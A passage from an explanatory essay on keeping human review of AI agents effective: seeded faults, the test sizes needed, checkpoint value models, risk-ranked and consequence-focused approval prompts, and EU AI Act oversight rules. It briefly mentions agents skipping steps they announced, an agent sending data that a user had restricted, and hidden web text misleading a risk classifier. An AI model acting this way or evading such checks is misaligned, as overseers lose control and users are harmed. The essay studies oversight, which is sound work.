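One objection is that a decline in people's skills might not matter if agents made few enough mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that nobody has shown that better training will remove the need for oversight. Both points are reasonable, but the objection doesn't require agents to be perfect.

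Out of 100 silent faults, reviewers with the advanced programmers' catch rate would miss 43, and reviewers with the beginners' rate would miss 83. If a better agent made only 50 faults in the same amount of work, the weaker reviewers would miss about 42, so halving the number of faults would make up for the whole difference in skill.

The gain disappears if the company uses the better agent to produce twice as much. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied did roughly double their output. With twice as many changes to review, the weaker reviewers would again face 100 faults and miss 83. Faults would also be rarer among the changes they read, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see.

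## How can a checkpoint be designed and tested so that it keeps working?

As agents make fewer mistakes, a company gets fewer chances to find out whether its reviewers would catch one. Airports have an extreme version of this problem because hardly any passenger carries a bomb. A security officer who had stopped noticing bombs could work for years before anyone found out, so many airports plant fake threats to test their officers.

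### Planting faults on purpose

A seeded fault is a known error that someone plants to test whether a reviewer catches it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

Airports call their version threat image projection. A computer adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. The system records each officer's catch rate for the artificial threats.

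That rate is useful only if it predicts how officers do with real objects. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a European airport, where 728 officers saw 1.2 million seeded images over four years. In 1,184 covert tests, the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers found the item 79% of the time. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on seeded images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, so they would find it about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for an average officer.

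Officers scored higher on seeded threats than in covert tests, so an officer who catches 90% of seeded threats probably catches a smaller share of real ones. One reason may be that some seeded images look fake, and an officer could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 seeded images and estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

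There is better evidence that seeding measures officers' performance than that it improves it. Airports hope it does both, because seeding makes threats less rare and gives officers feedback that real bags almost never provide. The average score at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, but officers may have come to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without them.

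A company could plant a dangerous command in a developer's everyday permission prompts, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the developer refuses, the product can reveal the test and ask about the real command. Planting faults in finished code needs more care, because a fault that the reviewer misses must not reach customers. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them before the company installs the change.

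Success rates in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment varied so much from fault to fault that a company could get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing which faults to include. A fairer mix would copy mistakes the company's own agents have made, including ones that are hard to notice, like the missing bills.

People also have to agree that the seeded action is wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers who each labelled the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a team that seeds a debatable action will measure its reviewers' tolerance for risk instead of their attention.

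### How many seeded faults are enough?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a reviewer's catch rate is closer to 14%, about what Anthropic's testers managed, or to 50%. It plants *n* faults and passes the reviewer if they catch at least a set number. For a reviewer with catch rate *c*, the chance of catching exactly *k* faults is

(*n* choose *k*) × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*),

where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* faults out of *n*. Adding up these chances gives the risk of misjudging each kind of reviewer:

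| Seeded faults | Catches needed to pass | A 14% reviewer passes | A 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 4% | 17% |
| 18 | 6 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 9 | 2% | 1% |

Eighteen is the smallest number of faults that keeps both risks below 5%, and it is enough only because the two catch rates are so far apart. With the same confidence, telling a reviewer who catches 40% of faults from one who catches 50% would take about 265 faults. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed roughly 100 seeded images per officer to get a first impression of which officers were stronger, and recommend more when a low score has consequences for the officer.

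The airport seeded 2.9% of its bags. At that rate, a reviewer has to check about 620 items to meet 18 seeded faults. A busy developer who answers every permission prompt might reach that number fairly quickly, but someone who reviews 100 pull requests a month would need six months, and their catch rate could change in that time. The company could instead combine the results for a whole team. It would then learn how well the checkpoint works, but little about any one person.

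### Review times and approval rates

Planting faults takes effort, but the logs already show how long a reviewer spends and what share of requests they approve. Extreme values of either can be a warning sign. A reviewer who approves a forty-line script in half a second hasn't read it, and a sudden jump in a team's approval rate is worth investigating.

It is much harder to judge a reviewer from ordinary review times and approval rates than from extreme ones. A long review may mean the reviewer was careful, confused or interrupted, and a perfect reviewer can have the same approval rate as one who refuses requests at random.

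Review time and refusal rate become less reliable measures once a manager uses them to judge reviewers. If reviewers must spend at least two minutes on each request, some will leave the window open while they answer email. If they must refuse at least 3% of requests, they can refuse every thirty-third one without reading any. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people have a reason to aim for it.

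Seeded faults can also become less useful as a test. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, which gives officers a reason to learn what the artificial images used to test them look like. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, but scores still rose until most officers were near the top. Meeting the minimum standard of reliability took 93 images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

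A reviewer judged only on catch rate can also score 100% by refusing everything, so a fair test must count how many harmless requests the reviewer refuses. The airport could not count this properly, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water.

### What a checkpoint is worth

A high catch rate isn't enough to justify a checkpoint if few harmful actions reach it or if reviewing costs more than the harm. A simple estimate of its value over some period is

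value = *H* × *c* × *L* − *K*,

where *H* is the number of harmful actions that arrive, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the average loss avoided by stopping one, and *K* is the cost of review.

The terms affect one another, because showing people more requests may lower the catch rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful, and a program ranks them by risk. Each harmful action would cost the company $1,000, and each prompt takes a minute of a developer's time, worth $1. All the numbers in this table are invented:

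| Prompts shown, riskiest first | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 60% | $2,400 | $20 | $2,380 |
| 100 | 8 | 50% | $4,000 | $100 | $3,900 |
| 300 | 9 | 30% | $2,700 | $300 | $2,400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14% | $1,400 | $1,000 | $400 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 shows the developer two more harmful actions but lowers the average number stopped from four to 1.4. The extra prompts would be worthwhile only if the catch rate stayed above 49%. The result in the table depends on how steeply the catch rate falls as prompts increase. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but that doesn't establish how steep the fall is.

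If an automated reviewer comes first, *H* includes only the harmful actions that get past it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused six of those. At the same rates, a person who checked all 1,000 actions after the automated reviewer would stop an average of about 0.06 harmful actions out of the ten. That would avoid $57 in losses, but the checking would cost $1,000. If each harmful action would instead wipe a live database and cost $100,000, the same person would save about $4,700 a week after costs. A large enough potential loss can justify keeping a person at a checkpoint even when they rarely catch anything, though a better checkpoint would save far more.

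Turan built a more detailed model of the same trade-off. A language model gave each of the 125 actions a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging request number *ℓ* correctly was

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until reaching 20% at the 65th. Turan tried different cut-off scores to see which let the fewest dangerous actions through:

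| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer stopped more danger when they saw fewer requests. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, and Turan says it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a real supervisor would see. When Turan ignored tiredness and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The case for asking less often therefore depends heavily on how quickly people tire, which Turan proposes to measure in a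 study of real reviewers.

### Asking about the riskiest actions

Agent products have been slow to rank their approval requests by risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products in April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions while the agent was running, but none adjusted its requests to the action's risk. The automated reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced that spring come close to doing this, since a program now answers most requests and only a few reach a person.

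AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules for deciding which actions need a person. If a language model made that decision after reading the same web pages as the agent, hidden text in them could mislead it into classifying an action as harmless. AWS would let agents read data freely, have one person approve low-risk changes, and set stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action. The waiting time could vary with the decision, as driving researchers recommend for takeover requests.

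The advice is sensible, but AWS gives no measurements to support it. Almost every file edit a coding agent makes is a low-risk change, so following the advice literally could still produce hundreds of prompts a day.

Ranking also creates a new way to miss mistakes, because a person can't catch what the program never shows them. The edit that drops customers without a postcode would probably rank near the bottom. A company can detect this kind of failure by seeding faults before the ranking. If the program shows the person 80% of them and the person catches half of those, the whole checkpoint catches 40%. Sending people a small random sample of low-ranked actions would help find mistakes that nobody thought of seeding.

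Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a plan or a batch of related actions. They can then see how the steps fit together, and Claude Code users engage more with plans than with single requests. But agents often skip steps they have announced, so a program would have to stop the agent when it departs from the approved plan or batch. Batching also means that one careless approval can let through twenty mistakes. It makes the most sense for similar, reversible actions, with a separate request for anything irreversible.

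### Prompts that state the consequence

Some of the people in the file-damage reports approved prompts that didn't contain the information they needed. Adding the exact command to the prompt doesn't always fix this, because the danger may come from something the agent did earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

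Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on requests like this. Eighty volunteers each saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
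| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, users who got the last kind of prompt read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the logged events behind it, and users had to decide for themselves whether this broke the restriction.

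Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided faster with the last prompt and approved fewer unsafe requests, which is another reason not to treat review time as a measure of care. When the danger passed through several files, people did equally badly with both prompts, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests in each group.

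Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. They also received accurate statements of the consequences, whereas in real use a program has to work these out. Hossain and colleagues' program detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it misses one, a prompt that describes a harmless consequence could be more misleading than one that shows only the command.

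*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during everyday browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and about a quarter of Chrome's. For insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. Both measured rates were lower than the 90% or more that Wang and colleagues repeat as a common belief about insecure-connection warnings.

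So people can still take warnings seriously after years of seeing them. These warnings interrupted people, described a danger and made the safe choice easy, whereas permission prompts usually appear for ordinary actions. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters, although their users and the number of warnings they saw may also have differed. The percentages don't show how often people caught real dangers, because many warnings about insecure connections are false alarms and someone who continued may have been right to do so.

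### Who decides, and when

Better prompts still show people the agent's proposal before they have thought about the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the agent's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Participants chose how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings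 to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Nobody could write their own version of every command before approving the agent's, but applying the idea to finished work addresses a specific weakness. In most of Dissanayake and colleagues' failed reviews, the participant never tested any specific way the code might be wrong. Before opening the new billing program, the second developer could list which customers should get a bill and what might cause one to be left out. The developer might then think of a missing postcode before the agent's tidy code and passing tests make the work look finished. A company could test this method by planting faults and comparing how many are found by reviewers who make such a list and by those who don't.

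The person who approves an agent's action is often the one who wants the job done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Every refusal delays the approver's own work. An airport officer has no personal stake in whether a particular bag gets through, although a long queue may put a different kind of pressure on the officer.

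In the billing example, the developer who promised the change by evening is a poor choice for final approver. A colleague would be better, but only if that colleague gains nothing from approving. If the team has a target to double the number of merged changes, everyone on it benefits when reviewers are lenient. A company that wants independent reviewers would have to exempt them from such targets and accept the delays their reviews cause.

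An independent reviewer also knows less about what the user asked for, and could wrongly assume consent, as Anthropic's automated reviewer sometimes did. It may be best to have the user say whether they asked for the action, and have somebody with nothing to gain judge whether it is safe and correct. This arrangement is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for better prompts.

### What European law requires

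*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

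These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screened job applicants could therefore fall within the first group, but one that speeds up a billing program would probably fall outside both.

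In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then do harm by giving everyone a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

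This criticism partly applies to Article 14. One provision requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers may be aware of this tendency and still give in to it, much as the developers who knew about security incidents still approved actions without close review. The requirement that people can stop the system is easier to meet and to check. The article also has a general requirement that oversight be effective, so a provider that only adds an "approve" button may not have complied.

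The airport's officers found 79% of real prohibited items, even though the job is monotonous and threats are very rare. Green's claim about people's abilities is therefore too strong if it means that people can't oversee automation at all. But the officers' task differs from judging an agent's commands, and they had training, frequent seeded tests and regular changes of position. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* also reports that European rules limit X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, though researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.

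Under Green's proposed alternative, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the case before the agency went ahead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a similar demand for evidence under the AI Act, including empirical evaluations of how well oversight works.

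European aviation law requires further training for airport officers whose catch rate for seeded threats falls below a set minimum. At many airports, they must also pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, and does not require anyone to measure it.
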